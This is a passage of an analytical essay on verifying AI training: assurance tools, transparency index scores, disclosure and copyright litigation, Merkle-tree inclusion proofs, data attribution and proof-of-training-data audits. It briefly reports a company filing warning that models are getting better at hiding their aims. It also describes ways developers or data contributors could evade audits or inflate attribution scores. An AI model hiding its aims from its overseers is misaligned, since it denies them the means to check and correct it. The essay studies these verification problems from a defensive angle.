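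More than 100 researchers and engineers met in San Francisco on 17 May 2026 for AViD, a workshop on this problem organised by two non-profits, FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. The event's page, *Workshop on Assurance and Verification of AI Development (AViD)* (2026), argues that users, regulators and insurers may all come to require stronger evidence as the consequences of failure grow.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the organisers' account of the workshop, gives several reasons for wanting evidence that does not expose secrets. Independent evaluators often see little of how a developer made its model, and they may have secrets of their own. Koen van der Veen of OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy tools, described a way to audit a model without the developer sharing the model or the auditor sharing its questions. This would let a government use classified tests.

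Users and auditors would also like to know that the running model is the one the evaluators tested. The organisers think current methods could confirm this. Such a check could also help the developer detect tampering by an employee or intruder. Anthropic has publicly promised to develop a prototype that ties each answer to a particular set of weights.

The most ambitious use is between rival developers. Leaders of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said it would be better for developers to slow down together, but none wants to slow down alone. Each developer would need proof that the others were keeping to an agreement, but would not want to show competitors the inside of its own data centres.

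The tools differ in what they can establish and in what they leave to trust:

| Tool | What an outsider learns | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | Which program and model a chip has loaded | The outsider must trust the manufacturer, and physical attacks may succeed. Current versions generally cannot handle the largest models |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | That a particular model produced an answer | Proving has been many orders of magnitude slower than inference, though the gap is closing |
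| Recomputation | Whether the same input gives the same output a second time | Small differences in how chips do arithmetic can change the output of an honest run |
| Physical sensors | Roughly what kind of work a data centre is doing, from signals such as power use | The readings are noisy and imprecise, which also helps to protect secrets |

The four methods have different weaknesses, so *AViD Workshop 2026* predicts that convincing evidence will come from combining them. Physical sensors, for instance, are the least precise but may be harder to deceive when the data centre belongs to a hostile government. At the workshop, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed mathematical proofs that software and hardware are free of certain flaws, and other speakers presented ways to detect tampering with chips.

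Many of the tools were not ready for use at scale in May. In December, *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026) still described them as unready to support a treaty on AI training, though its writer disclaims expertise. Evidence about a model's training is further off than evidence about its answers, and the workshop treated it as a topic for future research. Checked secrecy is therefore still mostly a plan, whereas anyone can already download Marin's records.

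Faster proofs would not remove another limitation, which is that an auditor can use a proof to answer only a question that someone has already stated precisely. Goodfire found the odd fan fiction because it could search the training data without knowing what it was looking for. An auditor who could submit only approved questions would probably have missed it. Confidential access to the data, of the kind van der Veen described for models, could partly solve this problem if the auditor were free to explore.

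### Whether a ledger would add anything

Supporters of open development can object that a ledger adds overhead to AI development without adding information. In the earlier example of the Welsh translations, the ledger held only a fingerprint of the dataset, whereas readers of Marin's catalogue can usually read the data itself. The catalogue also records its versions with Git, the software on which GitHub is built. Git identifies each version by a hash that covers the previous one, so anyone who has kept a copy can tell if the history has been rewritten. A blockchain protects its entries in much the same way, but Git needs no tokens or validators.

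Many parties can maintain a record of a model's training data together. According to Monitor's *Nova pot do popolne transparentnosti pri treniranju umetne inteligence*, a Slovenian news item from August 2026, the OpenWaldo project is developing a machine-readable list of this data. Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, leads the project. Volunteers can use Git and federated storage to check licences and correct errors, but the project offers no legal guarantee that the list is right.

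A ledger could still provide independent evidence of when a forecast was made. Marin posted its forecast as a comment on GitHub, where people with the right permissions can edit or delete comments. If the team had put a fingerprint of the forecast on a public blockchain, it could prove to a sceptic that the prediction came before the result. This would be cheap, and Marin could start doing it now without letting anyone else take part in training.

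Advocates of decentralisation can reply that a single publisher may stop publishing. Marin is open by policy, which it could change, and it relies on donated computing to train at scale. Google donated the computing for Marin's early models, and the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation, named after Nvidia's chief executive and his wife, provided it for the large model. If the next donor wanted secrecy, Marin would have to give up either its openness or the donated computing. A decentralised network could instead make publication a condition of payment, so that miners who kept their work secret would earn nothing.

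This reply is right about future models but is weaker for existing ones. People who have copied Marin's files will keep them whatever the team does, and could carry on the project if they found enough computing power. Outsiders would also notice if the dashboard went offline. A disclosure law could require a developer to stay open, and a decentralised network could also become less open, since its members may leave or vote for different rules.

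The objection from checked secrecy is that a single firm can use the same proofs. *AViD Workshop 2026* does not discuss decentralised AI, but the tools it describes do not depend on the number of participants. A zero-knowledge proof is just as valid when a large company produces it, and a chip can sign the same statement in that company's data centre as in a stranger's home. Ritual, one of the decentralised projects described earlier, relies on these two tools to make its answers checkable. If the tools are what make an answer trustworthy, a user gains little from the decentralised network.

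Advocates of decentralisation answer that a single firm chooses what to prove. It might prove that it serves the model that evaluators tested, without proving anything about the books in its training data. It might also document one training run perfectly and never mention another. The workshop's organisers recognise this second danger, and their list of research topics includes detecting large training runs that a developer has not reported.

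A company would have less choice about what to prove if a regulator, an insurer or a large customer demanded particular proofs. Decentralised networks have the same problem, because whoever writes the protocol decides which claims miners must support. If the protocol does not require evidence of where the network's data came from, the network will produce none, however many validators it has. Its members could vote to add this requirement, which a private company's customers cannot do, but they would vote with tokens, so the outcome would depend on who held them.

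## Whether business models explain the opacity

Advocates of decentralised AI trace the secrecy of AI companies to central control. If control were the whole explanation, companies that control their own models would all be about equally secretive. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which has scored leading AI companies since 2023, shows that they are not. ("Foundation model" is a term for a large model that people can adapt to many tasks.)

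### How the index scores a company

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition of the index and covers 13 companies. The team works mainly at American universities, and one member, Percy Liang, also helped start the open development project Marin. The index scores each company's leading model on 100 indicators, which are questions worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern what goes into the model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company handles the consequences. One indicator covers the five largest sources of licensed data, for example, and another covers the amount of computing used in the final training run.

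The team contacted 23 companies, and seven wrote reports that answered the questions. For six others, including Anthropic and xAI, the team compiled answers from public documents with the help of an AI agent. Two researchers then scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4 per cent of the 1,300 scores and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could then correct or add to their answers, which raised the average score by almost ten points. Companies earn points for answering the questions clearly, but the team does not inspect their computers to check that the answers are true.

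The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025, but these figures are hard to compare because the team changed its methods between editions. In 2023 it used only what companies had already published. In 2024 it kept the same questions but asked companies to submit reports. This request accounts for part of the rise, since the average company made new information public on 16.6 indicators.

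In 2025 the team kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, adapted 36 and added 55 new ones. Many requirements became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its language model as capable of "text generation", but it now has to list the abilities it deliberately trained for. A few became easier. For example, the team now asks for the five largest data sources instead of all of them. The list of companies changed too. The fall of 17 points is therefore a poor measure of how much less companies were willing to disclose.

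Even so, some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Stanford CRFM's website for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74 per cent of the companies contacted in 2024 agreed to submit reports, compared with 30 per cent in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points, and the French company Mistral's fell by 37. IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, improved their scores under the stricter rules.

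No later edition seems to have appeared by December 2026, so the latest scores describe models that companies were offering in May 2025.

### What companies disclose about data and computing

Companies disclosed least about what they put into their models. The table shows the share of available points each company earned in three categories. Data acquisition covers where the data came from. Data properties covers its size, languages and subjects, and whether outsiders can examine or rebuild it.

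| Company | Sells mainly to businesses | Open weights | Data acquisition | Data properties | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writer | Yes | No | 58% | 40% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | Yes | Yes | 92% | 0% | 22% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | 17% | 0% | 11% |
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Meta | No | Yes | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | 17% | 20% | 11% |
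| Google | No | No | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic | No | No | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | No | No | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| OpenAI | No | No | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Midjourney | No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral | No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | | | 31% | 15% | 26% |

Nine of the 13 companies named the firm that supplied their computing power, and this was the only question about inputs that a large majority answered. Only IBM and Writer said how much computing their final training runs had used, and only they said what their models cost. IBM put the cost of a small model, Granite 3 8B, at about $10 million, and Writer put its model's cost at $7 million to $8 million. Ten companies disclosed nothing about the energy, carbon or water involved in training.

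### Why central control is not a sufficient explanation

All 13 organisations are companies that control their own models, yet IBM scored 95 while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Control lets a company keep secrets, but IBM has as much control as xAI and keeps far fewer secrets, so something else must explain the difference.

The type of customer a company sells to may help explain how transparent it is. Four of the companies sell mainly to other businesses. Three of these (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) took the top three places, but the fourth, Amazon, scored 39. The four average about 68 points, compared with less than 30 for the other nine. Business customers have reason to ask about a model's data, because a model built on unlawful data could cause them legal trouble. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2025) has advised companies that use AI, as well as those that develop it, to keep detailed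 records of where data came from.

Open weights are a weaker predictor of transparency. IBM and AI21 Labs release their weights and average 81 points, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba also release theirs and average only 30. Writer keeps its weights closed and scores far higher than those three.

Comparing the kinds of information the same companies disclose gives better evidence that incentives matter. Twelve of the 13 companies published tests of their models' abilities, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. Good scores help sell a model, while evidence of danger can be used to sue the company. The same people control both kinds of information, so control cannot explain why companies publish one more readily than the other.

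Wan and colleagues reach a slightly different conclusion. They attribute the low average to incentives such as lawsuits and competition, but the wide spread to how much each company cares about transparency. Outsiders will find it hard to separate the two, because a company that appears to care more might have customers who ask for more transparency.

Thirteen companies are too few to settle whether business model affects transparency. If it made no difference, companies that sell to businesses would take all three top places only about once in 70 times. But the researchers also grouped the companies by region, by open weights, by membership of an industry forum and by whether they had signed a European code of practice. Dividing a small group in more ways makes it more likely that at least one division will show a striking difference by chance.

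Other factors could also explain these companies' lead. All four wrote their own reports, and companies that put more effort into the process scored better, although Google, OpenAI and Meta also wrote reports and finished in the middle. Scale could also matter, because a leading company may have more to lose by describing its methods. IBM and Writer disclosed the costs of models far cheaper than the leading ones, and Wan and colleagues note that companies disclose the least about computing for the models thought to have used the most.

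The index includes no decentralised networks, so an advocate of decentralisation cannot use the average score of 41 to show that centralised companies do worse as a group. It also leaves out non-profit and academic developers such as Marin and Ai2, which control their models centrally but publish nearly everything. If central control leads to secrecy, it probably does so only when the developer also has a motive to be secretive.

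### Trade secrets and California's disclosure law

A lawsuit by xAI contains the fullest public statement of the trade-secret motive. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires companies that offer generative AI to people in the state to publish a high-level summary of their training data. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, an explainer from the policy group CAIDP, companies must describe the sources and types of data, say whether it includes personal information or material that someone owns, and explain how they processed it and whether they used synthetic data.

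xAI, which Elon Musk founded, sued three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's argument that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". In a later motion, which Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports, xAI complained that the law would give competitors a "roadmap" to its methods. Its constitutional case has three parts. xAI says that the state would destroy its property by exposing trade secrets, that it would force the company to speak, and that the law is too vague to follow.

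On 5 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land, a trade news site, reports that Bernal accepted xAI's right to sue but found its property claim too abstract. To win on that point, xAI needed to show that the information covered by the law is a trade secret. The law firm Jones Walker stresses that Bernal did not decide whether the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and in July a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups joined a brief supporting California. CAIDP expected the appeals court to rule before the end of 2026.

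xAI's silence elsewhere is consistent with its argument, since it earned no points in either of the index's data categories. Its rivals have been less resistant. Hattingh, in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both published summaries under the law. Their compliance does not show that the secrets are worthless, though. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), nobody has explained how detailed a "high-level" summary must be. A company might therefore comply without revealing anything a competitor could use, but an author who wants to know about one particular book would learn nothing either.

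Decentralisation would not remove this motive. In a network where miners compete for rewards, a miner with unusually good data has the same reason as xAI to hide it. If the network paid only miners who disclosed their data, those with the best data might go elsewhere.

### Copyright liability

Disclosing training data can also be expensive. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors accused the company of training Claude on pirated copies of their books. According to Goodwin (2025), Judge Alsup ruled in June 2025 that fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, allowed Anthropic to train models on copyrighted books and to scan printed books it had bought. Fair use did not allow it to build a permanent library from pirated copies, and Alsup sent that part of the case to trial.

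Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, more than its revenue for the first half of 2025 ($1.16 billion). Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK* reports that a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026), a news item from a company that sells writing software, puts the first payments at about $2,203 per book.

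Under Alsup's distinction, a developer that bought every book has less to fear from publishing a list of them than one that downloaded pirated copies, whose list would give claimants evidence against it.

The settlement has also encouraged record-keeping that does little for outsiders. Ropes & Gray recommend that companies keep detailed records and promptly destroy any infringing datasets they find. Both measures reduce a company's legal risk, but the public can't read private records, and destroying a dataset removes material that an auditor would want to search.

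Anthropic is still at risk. In April 2026, it asked a judge to find that training Claude on copyrighted material was fair use, this time in a case that music companies brought (Konnath, 2026, *Anthropic Pushes Fair Use Defense In Music Cos.' IP Fight*).

A decentralised network would face a similar problem. A ledger entry that names a pirated collection is as useful to a claimant as a company's own list, so contributors have good reason to leave it out. Authors would find it harder to sue thousands of anonymous contributors than one company. This might make contributors more candid, but it might equally make them less careful about what they use.

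### Licences, customers and security

AI companies rarely name the sources of their training data, even when they have bought it lawfully. Journalists have reported many deals in which AI companies pay publishers and online platforms for material, yet Wan and colleagues found that only IBM disclosed its licensed sources. Anthropic's public summary for Claude Opus 5 does not name its licensed datasets. Outsiders know little about what such contracts cost or how much of the money reaches the people who created the work.

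Confidentiality clauses could explain some of this silence, but probably not all of it. A company can generally earn the index's point by stating clearly that a contract forbids it to answer, yet most companies still did not earn it. They may not want rivals to know which data they consider worth buying, or sellers to know what they have paid others.

Decentralised data markets might do better on this point than on the others. If a dataset's owner sells access through a smart contract, the price and the sale can be public by default. Large publishers would be hard to persuade, though, because they might earn more by negotiating privately.

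Some developers also train on what people type into their products, and those people may not know it. A company that wants to reassure users has to explain its practices, but a detailed explanation may alarm them. Customers do seem to care how their data is handled. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the company's share prospectus, lists problems with how Claude Fable retains data among the reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026.

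Privacy does not justify withholding all information about customers. Anthropic has published findings from a million conversations by grouping them into categories, so a company can describe how people use a model without exposing individuals. Yet no company in the index gave detailed figures for how much people used its leading model. Such totals would reveal little about any one person, although competitors and investors could learn a great deal from them.

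Some companies do not have the information. IBM and Writer told the index team that they lack important facts about how their business customers use their models. The team awards points to companies that admit such a gap and name who holds the missing information, which may partly explain why IBM and Writer scored high for usage data.

Companies also cite security, sometimes with good reason. Anthropic and Google both gave it as a reason for not answering some of the index's questions. But both companies, along with six others, described how they protect their models' weights from theft. Wan and colleagues argue that disclosing this level of detail does little or no harm to security. If companies can safely describe these defences, it is less clear why security should prevent them from disclosing the size of a dataset.

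The case for withholding the weights is stronger. A charity that had built Mythos would have had the same reason as Anthropic to keep the model from the public. Privacy can also matter without a profit motive, as it does for the partners in the non-profit Project Tapestry.

Spreading control among more people would not make dangerous weights or medical records safer to publish. It could make them harder to protect, because in many designs participants hold copies of the model.

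### Whether outside pressure works

If incentives cause much of the secrecy, changing them should reduce it even when control stays central. European law provides a rough test. The index gave Anthropic, Google and OpenAI no points for data properties in 2025, so none had adequately disclosed even the size of its dataset. All three have since published the summaries of training content that the European Union requires. The summary for Claude Opus 5 at least gives a rough size for the training text.

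These summaries are modest, and the researchers in Dublin who track them gave the largest American developers middling grades. The European Commission has been able to enforce the rules only since August 2026. In December the same researchers still could not find summaries for dozens of models that seemed to need one, so developers were not yet fully complying despite the prospect of enforcement.

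Signing the EU's voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models is less closely linked to openness about data. Companies that signed it scored slightly higher in the index, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people may use their models.

California's AB 2013 applies similar pressure but leaves each company to decide how much detail is enough, at least until a court or the state clarifies the law. The EU supplies a common template, which makes it easier to compare summaries and notice what is missing. AB 2013's supporters wanted consumers to be able to compare competing products, which is difficult if every company interprets the law differently.

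Investors can demand information too. Before a company first sells shares to the American public, it must file a prospectus, known as a Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June 2026 and made its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) public on 26 October, so the regulator could read the filing almost five months before the public could.

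Anthropic had earned no points for computing in the 2025 index, but its prospectus disclosed a good deal about it. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026. It had also signed seven contracts worth $630 billion in total, and could not cancel 70 per cent of this spending. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion after reading the same filing. Readers could at least check these figures against the filing. However, the figures cover the whole company, whereas the index's questions about computing are mostly about a single model.

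The prospectus is less helpful to people who are not investors. *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld, 2026), a newsletter article, reports that Anthropic tells investors courts have not conclusively settled how copyright law applies to training, and that it defends its own conduct as fair use. Investors therefore learn that the company could lose money in court, but authors would need a list of the books involved to know whether the dispute concerns them.

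Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues more broadly in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors* (2026) that Anthropic presents risks only as possible costs to itself, although they fill about 30 per cent of the filing. Anthropic mentions people's overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions the loss of skills that may follow. Chakravorti proposes a second document on the risks to everyone else.

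Anthropic also warns that its public statements about the dangers of AI "may be used against us in litigation". A company has to reveal risks to investors in its prospectus, but anything it reveals might later help someone who sues it.

The listing made all this information public, but the founders kept their control of the company, and readers can do little to change that. According to the *Form S-1*, a company that the co-founders own will have 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders. A trust whose members have no financial interest in Anthropic can elect a majority of the board, although Mowshowitz says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

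The prospectus is still the company's own disclosure, and its cover states that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of its contents. American investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, which gives Anthropic a stronger reason to be accurate than it has when answering a questionnaire. The threat of a lawsuit is a stronger check on facts that might eventually come out, such as a missed payment or a cancelled contract, than on claims about training data that nobody outside the company can examine.

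Some opacity would remain even if Anthropic wanted to reveal everything. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports a warning that the company could lose track of its own operations as Claude writes more of its code and does more of its research. Anthropic also expects that measuring how well its models follow their intended values may become harder, because the models have become better at hiding their aims. A disclosure law or a change of ownership would not remove this opacity, because a developer cannot report what it does not know.

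## Whether a shared record can show what data went into a model

A law can make a developer publish a summary of its training data, but the developer still writes the summary. Advocates of decentralised AI propose a shared record that nobody can secretly rewrite. Akther and colleagues, for example, argue that permanent entries assure people of the integrity of the data an AI system uses. Such a record can show that a dataset hasn't changed since someone registered it. To know what went into a model, an outsider also needs evidence that the developer used that dataset and no other.

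### How one hash can stand for a billion documents

A developer could publish a separate fingerprint for every document, but the list would be very long. A Merkle tree, like the one in the Welsh example, reduces it to a single hash. Suppose a developer has four documents, A, B, C and D. It hashes each of them, joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

$$h_{AB} = H(h_A \,\|\, h_B) \qquad h_{CD} = H(h_C \,\|\, h_D)$$

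Here $H$ is the hashing procedure, $h_A$ is the hash of document A, and $\|$ means writing one string after the other. Hashing the two results together gives the root:

$$\text{root} = H(h_{AB} \,\|\, h_{CD})$$

The developer publishes only the root. If C's author later asks whether C was in the set, the developer sends two hashes, $h_D$ and $h_{AB}$, without revealing A, B or D. The author hashes C, combines the result with $h_D$ to get $h_{CD}$, and then combines $h_{AB}$ with $h_{CD}$. If the result equals the published root, C was in the set.

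The two hashes make up an inclusion proof. Doubling the number of documents adds one layer to the tree and one hash to the proof, so a proof for one of $n$ documents needs about $\log_2 n$ hashes. For one document among about a billion ($2^{30}$), the proof takes 30 hashes, which is less than a kilobyte at the common size of 32 bytes each.

The same structure already protects websites. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021) specifies public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. It also includes a consistency proof, which shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries unchanged. For a log of a billion entries, this proof contains at most 31 hashes.

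### What an inclusion proof leaves open

C's author now knows that C was in the committed set when the developer published the root. As with the Welsh dataset, this does not show that the developer trained on the set, used no other training data, or obtained C lawfully.

Proving that a document is absent is harder. If the developer sorts the hashes before building the tree, it can prove this by revealing the two neighbouring entries that the missing document's hash would fall between, but someone must first check that the list is in order. Even then, the set could contain a lightly edited copy of a novel under a different hash while the original appears to be absent.

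Certificate logs face a similar problem and have a partial solution. They let a bank, for instance, notice a certificate for its website that it never requested, although Laurie and colleagues state that the logs do not prevent anyone from issuing a false certificate. The designers also want browsers to reject any certificate missing from the logs, so that a forger gains nothing by keeping a certificate out of them. Training data has no equivalent check. A model learns just as well from an unregistered book, and the finished weights will run on any suitable computer. A regulator could ban models with incomplete records, but it would first need a way to tell which records were incomplete.

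A company that runs its own log could show different versions of it to different people, so Laurie and colleagues treat each log as a party that users must trust. A blockchain makes it harder to show different versions because many computers agree on one. A centralised developer could get the same protection by posting its Merkle roots to a blockchain, as Marin could with its forecasts.

### What data networks add

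Several decentralised networks also try to record who supplied a document, who paid for it and whether it was any good, none of which a Merkle root shows.

The data network Ocean uses access tokens that can show who obtained a dataset, but a buyer might never train on it. Numbers Protocol records the descriptions and ownership histories of files. Each history starts with whoever registered the file, so a thief who registers a photograph before the photographer does would appear to be its first owner. Lui and colleagues describe how both networks are meant to work but do not measure how accurate the records are.

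Vana runs a more elaborate system. Its users export their data from large online platforms, which the law often entitles them to do, and pool it for training, as MIT's *Vana is letting users own a piece of the AI models* explains. Vana's *Proof of contribution* sets out how a pool checks a submission:

1. The contributor uploads an encrypted file and pays a small fee for a check.
2. The network assigns the job to a validator with trusted hardware, and the contributor sends it the key.
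3. The validator decrypts the file inside the protected area and runs the pool's test.
4. The validator signs a statement with a score between 0 and 1. It can also include separate scores for authenticity, ownership, quality and uniqueness.
5. A reference to the statement goes on the blockchain, and the pool can use the score to decide how many tokens the contributor receives.

The hardware can confirm which program ran and what score it gave. If that program scores a fabricated chat history as real, the hardware will still sign the wrong score. The only available description of these checks seems to be Vana's own, and it has no figures for how many fakes they catch.

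### Paying for data by its influence

Lui and colleagues report that Vana's validators score data with influence functions, which estimate how much one training example affects a model. Vana calls this "one recommended approach" and lets each pool choose its own rule. According to Vana (2024), a pool of financial data might reward complete and accurate transactions, while a pool of social media data might consider the account's age.

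The most direct way to measure a document's influence would be to remove it and train the model again, which is far too expensive to do for every document. An influence function estimates the result from the finished model. It considers what would happen if one training document, $z$, counted slightly more, and calculates how fast the model's error on some test item would change:

$$I(z_{\text{test}}, z) = -\nabla L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z)$$

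Here $L$ is the model's error on a single item, $\nabla L$ is the gradient of that error, and $H$ is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training error curves. A negative result means the document helps the model with the test item.

Suppose a model has one parameter, its Hessian is 2, and the gradient is 3 for the document and 4 for the test item. The influence is $-4 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times 3 = -6$. With 1,000 training documents, removing this one would raise the test error by about 6/1,000, or 0.006. A large language model has billions of parameters, so its Hessian has billions of rows and columns, and practical methods can only approximate it.

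Vana's *Model Influence Functions* illustrates the idea with handwritten digits. The most influential pictures tend to be ambiguous, such as a 2 that looks like a 7. Vana reports no test on a language model.

Others have run such tests, with poor results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, trained two chat models further on 20 harmful examples mixed with 230 harmless ones. Both models then complied with about 90 per cent of harmful requests, so the 20 examples clearly mattered. The researchers then tested methods for finding the training example that had most influenced each harmful answer. Three influence methods picked a harmful example at most 7 per cent of the time for one model and at most 21 per cent for the other. A simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, picked one at least 96 per cent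 of the time. The influence methods did much better when half of the examples were harmful, and when matching arithmetic problems of the same type.

Li and colleagues blame the approximations, the difficulty of knowing when training has settled, and a mismatch between changes in a model's parameters and changes in its behaviour. More recent research has not resolved the matter. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates only weakly matched what happened when researchers changed the data. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) describes the evidence as conflicting, since a standard word-matching search does better than gradient-based methods on some benchmarks and worse on others.

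Contributors can also manipulate the scores. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024) studied a scheme that pays for the most influential examples in each round. They tested attacks in which a contributor makes small changes to real data before submitting it. A contributor who knew what kind of data the developer used could train imitation models and adjust the submission until it scored well on them, which raised the payment to between 200 and 456 per cent of its original level. Another attack, which needed only query access to the developer's model, made the data look unusual and raised the payment to between 185 and 643 per cent. Unusual examples tend to receive high influence scores, which is also why Vana values ambiguous digits.

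Copying is an even simpler way to cheat. Many proposed markets would pay contributors according to the Shapley value, which is the average improvement their data makes across every possible order of arrival. Suppose one dataset improves a model by 12 points and someone submits an exact copy. Whichever arrives first adds 12 points and the other adds none, so each is credited with 6, and the copier takes half of the original contributor's pay. *Rethinking Data Value* (2025) proposes counting datasets only in the order people produced them, which would give the copy nothing. A ledger could help establish that order, although its dates show when a dataset was registered, not when it was created.

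*Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) proves that no payment rule can both divide rewards exactly as the Shapley value does and resist every use of false names. The paper's own method groups submissions that appear to come from the same source, so it depends on recognising which ones do.

### False entries and four replies

One objection to all these records is that a ledger preserves false entries, such as pirated novels registered as "licensed fiction", just as well as true ones. Advocates have four main replies.

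One way to discourage false entries is to require contributors to put down a deposit, which they lose if they are caught lying. Suppose a false entry earns $100 and the network catches one lie in ten. A lie then earns $90 on average before any penalty, so the deposit must exceed $900 to make lying unprofitable. If the network catches only one lie in a hundred, the deposit must exceed $9,900, which would also exclude many honest contributors. The deposit therefore deters lying only if someone can detect the lies. Vana can take tokens from validators who misbehave while running its blockchain, but this protects the ledger's operation and doesn't ensure that the contributed data is true.

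Loss of reputation can add to the penalty. Lui and colleagues describe how Fraction AI, another data network, gives trusted contributors priority and larger rewards and lowers the standing of those who submit poor data. This works best on people who plan to keep contributing, because someone with a single stolen collection can open an account, sell the collection and leave.

Another approach is to sign data where it originates. A camera, hospital or publisher could attach a digital signature when it creates a file, and any later change would make the signature invalid. Buyers would know the source if they trusted the signer and nobody had stolen its key. But a signed photograph can still show a staged scene. Signing also doesn't help much with the text already on the web, most of which is unsigned.

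Auditors can also check entries at random. If a share $f$ of the entries is false, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of $m$ is

$$1 - (1-f)^m$$

When 1 per cent of entries are false, a sample of 300 has about a 95 per cent chance of including one. If only one entry in a billion is false, the chance is about 3 in 10 million. Sampling is therefore good at exposing widespread fraud but very poor at finding one stolen novel. It cannot find documents that the developer left out of the record, because they have no entry to sample.

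### Comparing the record with the model

To detect omissions, an auditor needs evidence from the training run itself. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) named this problem "Proof-of-Training-Data" and proposed that the developer give an auditor a transcript containing the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. The auditor then tests whether training on that data could have produced those checkpoints.

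Under the protocol, the developer hashes every document before training, combines the hashes with a random number and uses the result to set the model's starting parameters and the order of the data. Changing any document would change the whole order. This makes it very hard to train on one dataset and later invent another that fits the same checkpoints. Choi and colleagues suggest using a Merkle tree for this step, so that the developer can reveal only the documents the auditor needs.

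The auditor next checks for signs of memorisation, because a model is temporarily better at predicting text it has just been trained on. Choi and colleagues measure this by taking the model's average loss on text it was never trained on and subtracting its loss on the document. If those figures are 3.2 and 2.9, the memorisation score is 0.3. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model is trained on the document and then slowly fade. The auditor also measures how far the parameters moved between checkpoints, and reruns any stretch of training that looks suspicious.

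The main experiments used a version of GPT-2, an old language model with 124 million parameters, which the researchers trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. They simulated several ways to cheat:

| Way to cheat | Result |
|---|---|
| Join the start of one run to the end of another, hiding the data behind the second | The parameters jumped at the join, and the model had no memory of the earlier data |
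| Invent checkpoints between the two runs to hide the jump | The invented checkpoints lacked the usual memory of recent data |
| Add undeclared data to one stretch of training | The memory test found nothing, but the parameters moved unusually far and retraining exposed the difference |
| Skip some of the declared data | The memory test detected the gap even when only 5 per cent was missing |

The memory tests used about 1.3 per cent as much computation as the original training when the auditor sampled 1 per cent of the data. Repeating suspicious stretches of training requires additional computation.

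The memory test fails in the case that matters most to authors, because an auditor cannot test whether a model remembers a document without knowing which document to try. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches of training would escape their other checks too, so the method cannot yet detect copyright violations. The method also does not cover reinforcement learning, where the developer cannot fix the data in advance because the model generates much of it during training. It could therefore miss much of what happens in post-training.

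*Training Witnesses*, from September 2026, describes a more reliable way to detect added data. The developer's system records a fingerprint of the parameters before and after every update, together with a hash of the data. It then repeats a random selection of updates to check that the declared data produces the recorded change. In tests on a model with 100 million parameters, repeating 1 per cent of the updates almost always caught added, removed or substituted data in the amounts that earlier research found sufficient to poison a model. For a model with 2 billion parameters, the method added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use.

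A single book would still be easy to hide. A 100,000-word novel is perhaps 130,000 tokens, and each update in Choi and colleagues' main experiment used 491,520. A developer could therefore fit the whole novel into one update, and a check that repeats 1 per cent of updates would miss it 99 times out of 100. The same check would miss undeclared data spread over 300 updates only about one time in 20. Repeating more updates makes detection more likely but takes more computation.

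The practical version of *Training Witnesses* also relies on a program that runs on the developer's own machines. The program's code is scrambled, and *Training Witnesses* assumes that the developer cannot alter or imitate it, though a developer with enough to gain might try.

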